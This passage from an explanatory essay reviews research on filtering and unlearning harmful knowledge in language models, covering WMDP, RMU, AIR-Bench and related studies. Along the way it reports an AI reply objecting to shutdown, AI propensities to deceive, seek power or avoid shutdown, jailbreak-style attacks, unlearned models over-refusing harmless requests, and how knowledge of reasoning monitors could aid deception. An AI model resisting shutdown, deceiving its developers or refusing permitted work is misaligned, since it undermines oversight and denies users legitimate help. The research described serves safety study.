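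Influential passages can also come from unexpected subjects. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the largest model, one of the most influential passages was a scene from a science fiction novel with a talking computer. Another described a man close to death in a desert, a story that would not be grouped with documents about AI if they were sorted by subject. For a much smaller model, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply.

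Grosse and colleagues list several reasons to treat these estimates with caution. The method approximates small changes around a finished model and probably misses larger shifts during training. They could search only a fraction of the corpus, and they studied models before the training that turns them into assistants. They also found that influence usually came from many passages, so deleting the few most influential ones would probably not remove what the model had learned.

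### Comparing harm categories with the literature

No published study appears to have measured how much the harm categories in AI policies overlap with the groupings in a map of the literature. Some researchers have compared related policy categories with large collections of papers, but not to test what a language model should know.

The crudest way to group knowledge by risk is to rate whole fields. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), a study of Chinese research and international collaboration, assigns each of up to 24 subject categories to a high, medium or low tier of dual-use concern, a method described there as coarse. Every paper in a field gets the same rating, so the rating can't show which papers caused the concern.

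Officials can also search for the terms on a control list. *The TIM Dual-use dashboard* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Commission tool that runs more than 380 keyword searches across over 102 million papers, patents and research projects. The searches follow the EU's list of goods and technologies that need permission for export, along with some newer technologies. Somebody still has to assess whether the documents it finds need such permission. The tool's ten main categories, which include electronics, lasers and aerospace, group documents by technology rather than by harm.

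In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints for terms from US oversight rules and an international export control list. They found matches in 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 percent. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent matches on 17 criteria and flagged 232. If the same rate held for the other matches, about 1 percent of all the preprints would be flagged.

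That figure is uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored every paper three times, and its scores were too inconsistent to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of the 17 criteria. Its average score was 1.16 out of 5, while another model's average for the same papers was 0.19. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale check by human experts, and they point out that a flag shows what information is available but doesn't measure what anyone could do with it.

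*Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It found 20,099 PubMed papers with "gain of function", the phrase policymakers use for risky experiments on pathogens, in the title or abstract. More than 73 percent concerned mutations in human genes, with no microbe involved. After automatic sorting and human review, 145 papers seemed relevant to the policy. Of those, 59 were reviews or commentary and 86 were experimental, and only 15 of the experimental papers appeared to meet the government's criteria for dangerous work. If the phrase were used to find such experiments, only 0.07 percent of the results would be correct.

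Its recall may also be poor. Godbold and colleagues had separately collected 62 papers on related experiments, and only a dozen used the phrase. Not all 62 would meet the criteria, so this isn't a true recall figure, but it suggests that scientists seldom describe the work in the policymakers' terms.

Expert readers classify papers better than a keyword does, but they don't always agree. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a longtime collaborator of several of the researchers, describes how three biodefense professionals, each with more than 15 years of experience, judged 22 papers on viruses. All three agreed that nine were dangerous gain-of-function research and that six were not, but they split on the other seven.

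## Which harm categories correspond to a body of knowledge at all?

Nobody could collect a set of papers for harassment equivalent to the virus papers that the biodefense professionals disagreed about. People insult one another without studying how, and a model can learn to do so from arguments almost anywhere on the web.

Policies list both kinds of harm. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collects the risks named in eight sets of government rules from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. It sorts the risks into 314 narrow categories and groups those into 45, then 16, then four broader ones. The risks include hate speech, political persuasion, unfair market practices and automated decisions about people.

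### Facts, skills and inclinations

A harm category is *knowledge-based* if a model would contribute to the harm mainly by supplying specialist facts. It is *behavior-based* if the model would contribute mainly through a general skill, such as fluent writing, or an inclination, such as a readiness to insult people. A rough check is to imagine a model that complies with every request but has never trained on specialist literature. It would be of little use to someone making a nerve agent, but it could write a convincing letter from a fake bank.

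| Harm category | What the model mainly contributes | Where a corpus contains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Specialist facts and methods | Mostly in a few technical fields |
| Cyberattack | Security knowledge and general programming skill | Partly in writing on security, partly in ordinary code |
| Fraud and disinformation | Fluent, persuasive writing | Nearly everywhere |
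| Harassment and toxic speech | An abusive manner | Forums, comments, fiction, quotations |
| Discrimination | Biased judgments | Throughout text about people |
| Privacy violations | Facts about individuals | Scattered, with no common subject |
| Careless medical, legal or financial advice | Specialist facts without due caution | In fields that nobody wants to remove |

These divisions are approximate. Some frauds require knowledge of banking, and a model that knows a lot of virology does no harm if it reliably refuses to misuse it. The last row shows that matching a category to a body of knowledge isn't always useful. Zeng and colleagues gave models a customer's financial profile and asked whether the customer should get a loan. Most models gave a decision without warning against relying on it. Removing finance from the corpus would be a poor way to make them add that warning.

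AIR-Bench can't show which categories rest on knowledge, because Zeng and colleagues score a model by how often it refuses the 5,694 prompts, which measures behavior in every category. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the prompts are single exchanges, and that the benchmark comes with no explanation of how its scores translate into risk when people use a model. An unlearning experiment gives better evidence, because researchers change the model and then compare categories.

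### Unlearning tested on AIR-Bench

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, wanted to know whether a model that unlearns some harmful answers also loses others. Their forget set had 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Their retain set had 1,000 ordinary conversations. One of their methods minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

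total loss = α × (loss for harmful answers) + γ × (loss for refusals) + (loss for ordinary answers)

The first term falls as the harmful answers become less probable, and the other two fall as refusals and ordinary answers become more probable.

The effect spread well beyond the 100 requests. The researchers tested Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on 100 different HarmBench requests, combined with prompts that people had written to get around a model's safeguards. The model gave harmful answers 67.8 percent of the time before unlearning and 0.8 percent afterward. Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason. Inside the model, harmful answers on quite different subjects formed one cluster, apart from harmless answers. Harmful answers on different subjects also share steps and stock phrases.

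A grouping by harm therefore does exist inside the model, but it is a grouping of answers. The facts behind them seem to have survived. When the researchers asked 100 harmless questions on related matters, such as how a city's water supply works, Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97. It also became more cautious, refusing 29.6 percent of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 4 percent. This looks much more like a change in behavior than a loss of knowledge. (Zhang and colleagues use "harmful knowledge" broadly enough to include a racist joke.)

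They then tested the same model on AIR-Bench, with 15 questions from each of its 16 categories and an automated method for getting around safeguards. They discuss failures in seven categories, which they put into two groups:

- **Subtle or implicit harms:** discrimination and bias, harm to children, and hate and toxicity. A request to sort people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased result, for example, but there is no particular fact that the model could forget to prevent this.
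- **Harms that depend on context or policy:** operational misuse, violence and extremism, privacy, and sexual content. Instructions for a chemical sprayer might help a gardener or an attacker, and a dating script for young adults might be acceptable under one company's policy and not another's.

Another explanation came from the requests in HarmBench itself that still succeeded, many of which were open-ended, such as a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was inflated. Zhang and colleagues found that two harmful answers to that request used different arguments, while two sets of bomb-making instructions overlapped heavily. They call the knowledge used in the genocide articles dispersed. A writer can invent endless versions of a false argument, so no forget set could contain them all.

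The pattern fits the distinction between facts and behavior, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With 15 questions per category, a single answer moves the failure rate by almost seven percentage points. More importantly, the researchers trained on HarmBench, rather than on a forget set built for the AIR-Bench categories, and measured how far the unlearning extended to those categories. By Zeng and colleagues' count, HarmBench covers only 12 of AIR-Bench's 45 mid-level categories, and discrimination against protected groups is not among them. Unlearning may have failed on discrimination partly because the forget set had no examples of it.

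### When removing toxic text backfires

Data filtering gives a cleaner test because researchers choose what to leave out of the training text. Developers have long filtered out toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this made models less likely to produce toxic text, as expected, but also worse at recognizing it. A company that wanted a model to moderate a forum would therefore have reason to avoid such a filter.

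Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic, including *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The table gives average toxicity on one test, scored from 0 to 100.

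| Treatment after training | Clean text only | 10 percent from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. However, strong steering damaged it more, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the steered clean model. Li and colleagues also tested the strongly steered models against an automated attack. It succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the clean one, a gap of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

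Their explanation is about how models store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If v(i) is the direction for concept i, with length 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added examples of it. If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained on little abusive text can't easily suppress it without disturbing something else. Among the larger models, simple classifiers did detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the one whose training data was 25 percent 4chan text.

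To study the removal of existing text, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. All the models then had standard safety training, followed by harmless extra training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. After that, a model trained on the full corpus complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 percent for a model trained only on pages that scored 0.

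Maini and colleagues got much better results by adding text, and they conclude that safety "is not about censorship." Compliance fell to 33.6 percent when they included unsafe pages rewritten to explain the dangers. Examples of refusals brought it down to 25.1 percent, and lessons on why certain behavior is harmful brought it down to 20 percent.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compared four versions of a model. With ordinary text generation, the version trained entirely on safe text was the least safe. The other three versions had all received rewritten pages and examples of refusals, and none had trained on the raw corpus. The result therefore shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text with those additions, but not that filtering is worse than doing nothing.

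Other results, however, favor removing or rewriting toxic text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers deleted the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39 percent of the total, from the training corpus of some very small models. Bias fell significantly, and by more than when they deleted the same number of harmless sentences. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text substantially reduced toxicity, though the models wrote slightly worse. These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' table, where the clean model was also less toxic before any treatment. The puzzle mainly concerns what happens later, when developers try to correct a model or users try to get harmful output from it.

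### The proposed answer

Filtering worked as intended for specialist biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models trained without the flagged documents lacked the targeted knowledge and learned it slowly even when researchers tried to teach it to them. Why would filtering give lasting protection against this knowledge but not against toxicity?

Maini and Li and their colleagues suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behavior in order to resist it. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that this applies only to *propensities*, inclinations such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering knowledge is different because it is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, and a model can't supply the result of an experiment it has never read about.

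The paper includes a small test of half of this idea. Its researchers tried to make two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one unfiltered, comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly better at withstanding further training, and was much more vulnerable to one type of prompt attack. These results support the view that filtering is a poor defense against compliance, though the researchers caution that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

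The other half rests on a comparison between experiments that differ in too many ways. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and the toxicity models between 1 and 1.7 billion. The filters and measurements also differed. Researchers mostly tested whether the biology models could pick the right answer to a factual question, while for the toxicity models they looked at what the models wrote or whether they complied. Filtering might remove a model's knowledge of virology without changing its propensity to try to help anyone who asks about it.

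### What would test it

A fair test would train models of the same design on four copies of one corpus. Researchers could remove specialist biology from the first copy, toxic text from the second, both from the third and a random selection of the same size from the fourth, then measure each model's factual knowledge and behavior. If the proposal is right, removing biology should durably lower factual scores, while removing toxic text should give little lasting protection against bad behavior.

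The proposal also combines two properties that don't always occur together: precision and concentration in a few documents. High school chemistry is precise, but it appears in a vast number of documents. If a filter's success depends mainly on precision, it should work about as well on high school chemistry as on advanced virology. If concentration matters more, the filter should do worse on the chemistry, because some of it would always get through. Researchers could test this by filtering harmless subjects of different rarity.

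*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test so far. It shares a lead researcher with *Deep Ignorance* and uses that study's unfiltered model as a baseline. The researchers designed a filter to target a propensity, the tendency of an AI system to deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. The filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option.

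The unfiltered model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, and the filtered model 31 percent. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. Filtering therefore reduced a propensity, which one would not expect from a strict reading of the proposal. Adding invented stories and articles about AI systems that behave well reduced it far more. When these made up about 1 percent of otherwise unfiltered training text, the model chose the bad option 9 percent of the time on the first set of questions and 6 percent on the second. Adding the filter made little further difference.

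This propensity may be unusually easy to filter because it concerns a particular subject, AI, which has its own vocabulary, so a list of terms can find much of the relevant text. Abuse can turn up in text about any subject. The test was also simple, with two options and no follow-up, and Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once.

Evidence on filtering in later stages of training is mixed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that uses predictions of how training examples will affect a model's behavior. On a multiple-choice test it often limited the harm from ordinary conversation data, but on a second test its advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model learned from its own answers under the guidance of a badly behaved teacher model. Filtering removed the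 15 to 20 percent of answers that looked incoherent or misaligned. One student's rate of bad behavior was 39.6 percent with the filter and 39.3 percent without it, and two other students gave similar results, so the tendency to behave badly evidently passed through answers that looked fine.

Rathi and Radford treat filtering for dangerous capabilities and filtering for character as separate lines of research, but some harms involve both capability and character. For example, a model has to be inclined to deceive its developer, and it can do so more easily if it knows how developers monitor its reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering out detailed writing about this monitoring may still be useful, even where good examples do more to shape the model's inclination.

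## What does unlearning take out when it aims at a harm category?

Biological weapons come closer than most harm categories to matching a body of knowledge, so they are a good test of what unlearning removes. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions to measure what a model knows about weapons, then used unlearning to make several models fail them. Much of the later work builds on this benchmark.

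### Turning weapons into questions

The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The latest revision, from November 2026, has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25 percent right. Despite its name, the benchmark covers cyberattacks but not nuclear or radiological weapons.

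The biology questions fall under six headings. A virologist would recognize several of them as research topics, such as viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Others, such as bioterrorism and enhanced pandemic pathogens, come from policy. The cybersecurity and chemistry headings mostly follow the steps of an attack. In cybersecurity, they go from studying a target to finding weaknesses, exploiting them and keeping control afterward, and in chemistry, from obtaining materials to using the finished weapon.

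Viral vectors have a distinct body of papers, but it is hard to find one for a step in an attack. Chemists purify harmless substances every day, for example. The largest chemistry heading, with 127 questions, is general knowledge. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions are about finding weaknesses, most of them under headings such as reviewing functions and dissecting network traffic. These questions test skill as well as facts, and people who defend computer systems need the same skill.

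The benchmark uses proxies for the most dangerous facts. Experts in each field flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues dropped those questions. For biology and chemistry, two further experts checked every question. Outside lawyers also helped the team assess the benchmark against US export controls.

### Turning questions into papers

Unlearning needs text as well as questions, and for biology the forget set includes the PubMed papers that the question writers used. Li and colleagues say that their method should work without access to the questions, because they want it to remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. The method meets this requirement in the sense that the model never trains on the questions. But it does train on the papers behind them, which makes the test easier than it would be with independently chosen papers.

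For cybersecurity, the researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages on attack techniques. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they kept those that scored at least 9. Under the rating instructions, a passage counted only if it had enough clear technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack, so a textbook or general resource about attacks without that detail did not count.

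The retain sets were meant to protect nearby knowledge. For biology, the researchers sampled general papers, excluding any that were in the forget set or contained keywords from the questions' topics. For computing, they searched for subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. Neither set was well suited to protecting the closest harmless material. If our vaccine paper concerned a virus that appeared in the questions, the keyword rule would have excluded it. None of the computing search terms covered security, so that set would include writing on cyber defense only by accident.

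In the end, Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of either. Their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. They attribute this to the model relearning what it had just lost when the two sets are similar. If their explanation is right, general biology papers still contain some of what a model learns from the forget papers, even after keyword filtering.

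They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

### How RMU works

The method is called *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU). A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. RMU changes the model so that these lists become useless on forget text but stay the same on retain text.

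The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose a random direction u, and fix a number c that sets how large the disturbed signals should be. They then train the model to minimize two losses, both measured at a single layer:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖new signal − c × u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖new signal − original signal‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

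The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, so each loss is a squared distance. The first loss falls as signals on forget text move toward an arbitrary point. The second stays low if signals on retain text stay close to where they were, and α sets its weight.

Real signals have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two and c × u were (6, 8). If the signal for a token in a virology paper is (1, 2), its forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61, and training pushes the signal toward (6, 8). If the signal for a token in a Wikipedia article has drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), its retain loss is only 0.25. But the researchers set α to 1,200 for one model, which would make the penalty for that drift 300. Training can therefore garble the model's signals on virology papers only in ways that hardly affect its signals on encyclopedia articles.

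In experiments, large signals in an early layer made it hard for later layers to process the text. Training changes only three layers, which saves memory and time. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, the researchers alternate between them with each update.

Neither loss refers to harm. The forget loss applies to every token in a forget paper, including the introduction, the statistics and the acknowledgments. The retain loss protects whatever resembles the retain text. Both sets poorly represent a large area of knowledge between them, such as ordinary virology. How unlearning affects that knowledge depends on how similar the model's signals are for the different kinds of text.

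### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. They used WMDP to measure what they wanted to remove and MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to measure what they wanted to keep. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
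| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
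| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU lowered scores on the targets most of the way to chance and hardly changed the average over all MMLU subjects. The models were also nearly as good in conversation as before. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them lowered the WMDP biology score by only about 4 points but lowered the MMLU score by 13.

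But the MMLU average covers 57 subjects, so it hides large losses in the few closest to the unlearning target, such as virology. Guessing scores 25 percent, so a fairer measure is how much of its lead over guessing a model keeps after unlearning. Yi-34B kept 92 percent of its lead in college biology, 36 percent in computer security, and none in virology, where it scored slightly below chance. Mixtral kept more, but still lost well over half of its lead in virology.

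Li and colleagues describe the lost material as introductory virology and computer security, and conclude that RMU "unlearns too much". The models lost textbook knowledge of cybersecurity even though the rating instructions were meant to keep textbooks and general resources out of the forget set. What the models forgot seems to match the subject more closely than the harm.

The researchers blame the choice of WikiText as the retain set, since encyclopedia articles give RMU little information about which biology knowledge to leave intact. They released their unused retain sets so that others could develop methods that make better use of them. Better sets would probably help, but they would need to include ordinary virology and defensive security, the texts most likely to teach the model what unlearning is meant to remove.

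The team used 122 sensitive biology questions it had withheld to test whether the public questions were good proxies. Zephyr-7B had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after RMU. This suggests, as the researchers conclude, that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge. It doesn't show that RMU affected only dangerous knowledge, because the model's score on harmless virology also fell to chance.

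### The same problem in law and physics

In a side experiment that involved no harm category, Li and colleagues used textbooks to remove knowledge of physics, law or economics from Zephyr-7B, then tested the model on a neighboring subject it was supposed to retain.

| Subject to forget | Score on it | Neighboring subject | Score on neighbor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
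| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

RMU removed all three targets, but removing law lowered the model's score in jurisprudence, the theory of law, by even more points than its score in law. A large loss there is not surprising, since a textbook on one explains much of the other. The drop in mathematics was small in points, but the model started less than 10 points above chance and lost more than half of that lead. Econometrics was least affected. The damage to virology therefore wasn't peculiar to dangerous subjects, since RMU had the same difficulty with law, where the forget set was an ordinary subject and nobody had to translate a harm into documents first.

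### A test built from regulations

WMDP measures whether a model knows the answer to a question, but developers also want to know whether it would give users harmful answers. For *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They started with terms that regulations and standards classify as hazardous, and added technical synonyms that only trained people would recognize. They then had a language model vary the requests, and used smaller models to check that the requests could draw out harmful answers.

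Like export controls and the chemical weapons schedules, their test starts from official lists. Unlike a keyword filter, it checks the response. Many models did badly, and GPT-4.1 answered half of the requests in ways that violated common AI company policies.

Unlearning reduced the risk that Jiang and colleagues measured, but it also lowered scores on science-heavy tests. A similar drop occurred in the WMDP experiments, although the harms and the form of the test were different. A model may therefore give fewer harmful answers because it has lost some particular dangerous knowledge or because it has become worse at science in general, and counting harmful answers is not enough to tell which.

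### Removing information and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that even if a model could unlearn exactly the documents its developer chose, that wouldn't control what the model can produce or what people do with it.

Part of their argument is historical. Unlearning research grew largely out of privacy law. The EU's data protection rules let people demand that a company delete their personal data, and researchers wanted a way to remove one person's records from a model without training a new one. The developer can point to those records in the training data. Developers later asked the same field to remove things like the idea of Spiderman or the ability to explain a toxic molecule. These are patterns that a model may have put together from many documents, and there may be no specific document the developer can point to.

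Bogen and colleagues therefore separate *removal*, which takes away the influence of particular training data, from *suppression*, which keeps unwanted content out of a model's outputs. The most thorough form of removal is to train a new model from scratch without the data. This is so expensive that researchers have looked for shortcuts. Some reduce the amount of retraining. Others adjust the existing model and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is similar to a retrained one. Nearly all the methods with proofs apply to models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and they don't carry over easily to models that write text.

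Even removing everything in the forget set has limited effects on outputs, as with the image model that learned Mickey Mouse from holiday photographs. People value these models largely because they generalize beyond their training text, and a developer can't expect them not to generalize to the material that was removed.

RMU doesn't fit neatly on either side of the distinction. It changes the model's parameters, but it starts with a model already trained on the papers, and there is no proof that the result resembles one that wasn't. A model never trained on virology would presumably write fluent nonsense about it, but an unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish when the researchers pressed it with two reworded WMDP questions. However, a simple classifier trained to read the right answers from the model's internal signals did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that RMU does more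 than stop the model from giving the answers. Li and colleagues say that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes so few layers. Unlearned knowledge has often proved recoverable.

Developers have even less control over downstream use. Bogen and colleagues compare generative AI to a personal computer, which someone could use to commit fraud or write a Broadway musical. Suppressing only the harmful outputs would require predicting what people would do with each one in an unlimited number of situations. This is a particular problem for harm categories because policies define them partly by an actor and a consequence. Unlearning can lower the uplift a model provides, but it can't remove an answer for an attacker without also removing it for a vaccine developer who asks the same question.

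Li and colleagues suggest that developers deal separately with who is using the model. Under *structured access*, ordinary users would get the unlearned model, while approved users, such as biologists working on defenses, could apply for the original. The developer would have to check who its customers are and what they intend. This would make the loss of virology more tolerable for researchers who obtain approval, but a student without approval would still get the model with virology removed.

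The two teams disagree less than the title *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* might suggest. Li and colleagues want a model that is less useful to an attacker, and they recommend combining unlearning with other safeguards. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits. They mainly object to laws or policies that treat it as a guarantee, and they want policymakers to adjust what they expect a developer's reasonable best efforts to achieve. For a harm as severe as a biological weapon, even a partial reduction could matter a lot.

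### One concept in two contexts

WMDP's questions about harm and the ordinary exams used alongside it cover different material, so failing one and passing the other doesn't show whether a model can still use a particular concept safely. *ConceptGuard* (August 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this directly, with 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 dual-use concepts. Each pair has a harmful answer and a benign one that use the same concept. The most common concepts are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), with 219.

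The harmful answers came from an existing collection written by GPT-3.5. For each of these, GPT-5 wrote a benign question about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. The researchers trained models on both kinds of answer, applied four unlearning methods to the harmful ones, and asked new questions of both kinds. Another model scored the replies for harmfulness and helpfulness. They then calculated

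contextual separation = helpfulness on benign questions − harmfulness on harmful questions

A model that refuses everything would score about 0, and so would one that helps with everything. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
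| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the harmful answers, removed the harm along with most of the model's helpfulness. RMU did better than the other three methods on this model, but its separation was only half that of a version never trained on the harmful answers. RMU also left the model more harmful than the original. Training on refusals gave better separation than any unlearning method, although it doesn't remove knowledge.

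RMU worked better on larger models. Among three versions of Qwen-2.5, another open model, separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Removing part of the forget set made little difference, so the problem wasn't simply that the set was too large.

Which concepts a model could separate depended more on the model than on the unlearning method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts on the smallest Qwen model for three of the four methods, but among the three worst on Llama for all four. If this holds more widely, policymakers couldn't write a general list of topics that are safe to unlearn, because a topic that separates well in one model might separate poorly in another.

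These results provide little evidence about catastrophic weapons. The researchers left out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism, so the benchmark mostly concerns fraud, disinformation and harms of similar severity. The models had also learned the harmful answers shortly before unlearning them, whereas a model learns virology gradually from a vast corpus. Different models wrote the harmful and benign answers, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart than in real text.

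### Shared signals inside the model

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) proposes an explanation for this kind of damage, sometimes called *concept bleeding*. Harmless and hazardous work in a field share vocabulary and sentence patterns, so a model trained to predict the next token learns to represent them similarly. According to Ronchetti, these representations are most similar in the early and middle layers and separate mostly in the deeper ones. RMU computed its losses at the seventh of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. If Ronchetti is right, the model may have had little basis at that depth for distinguishing a vaccine question from a weapons question.

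Ronchetti's method, published in October 2026, begins with the knowledge to be kept. It runs benign questions from the same field through the model and finds the directions in which the internal signals are strongest. If V is a matrix with those directions as its columns, then

P = I − VVᵀ

is an operation that strips a signal of everything that lies along them. (I is the operation that leaves a signal unchanged.) The method lets unlearning act only on what remains. For a signal h, a layer that used to compute Wh now computes

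Wh + ΔW × Ph

where ΔW is the change made by unlearning. If h lies entirely along the benign directions, Ph is zero and the output is the same as before.

Suppose each signal has two numbers and benign questions vary only in the first. P turns a benign signal of (3, 0) into (0, 0), so unlearning can't affect it. P turns a hazardous signal of (3, 2) into (0, 2), so unlearning can act on the 2 but not on the 3, which both kinds of question share. The method protects benign knowledge by leaving in place any hazardous knowledge that the model represents the same way.

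Ronchetti found that this left plenty of room to work with in four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. In the layers that the method changes, all in the last quarter of each model, about 8 percent of the dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in benign signals.

The amount of hazardous knowledge the method removed varied widely. On pairs of dual-use questions, one version cut the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B complied with harmful requests from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, but Gemma-3-4B's rate fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. Both models kept perfect accuracy on the matching benign questions. A second version, which edits the weights in one step without training, lowered WMDP cybersecurity scores from 41.1 to 39.1 percent on Gemma and from 38.4 to 31.5 percent on Granite, another small model. RMU had lowered larger models' scores to about 30 percent from higher starting points, but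 their performance on ordinary computer security also dropped sharply.

The guarantee is also limited to signals that lie along the directions found in the benign questions, and a different benign question could easily produce a signal that lies partly outside them. Someone has to write those questions and choose which uses of virology or computer security they represent. A vaccine laboratory whose work resembled none of those uses could still find that the model had lost knowledge the laboratory needed.

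## What gets removed when text about biological weapons is filtered out?

Data filtering, unlike unlearning, leaves a set of removed documents that people can read. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues printed twelve documents removed by a filter they had built to find text related to biological weapons. The twelve include a study of hepatitis patients, a news story about oil prices, and a Wikipedia article about a canceled basketball tournament.

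The researchers came from the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a safeguard for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't monitor the users of such a model or recall it, so the knowledge it contains at release matters a lot. They targeted the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues had used for unlearning.

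### A word list, then a classifier

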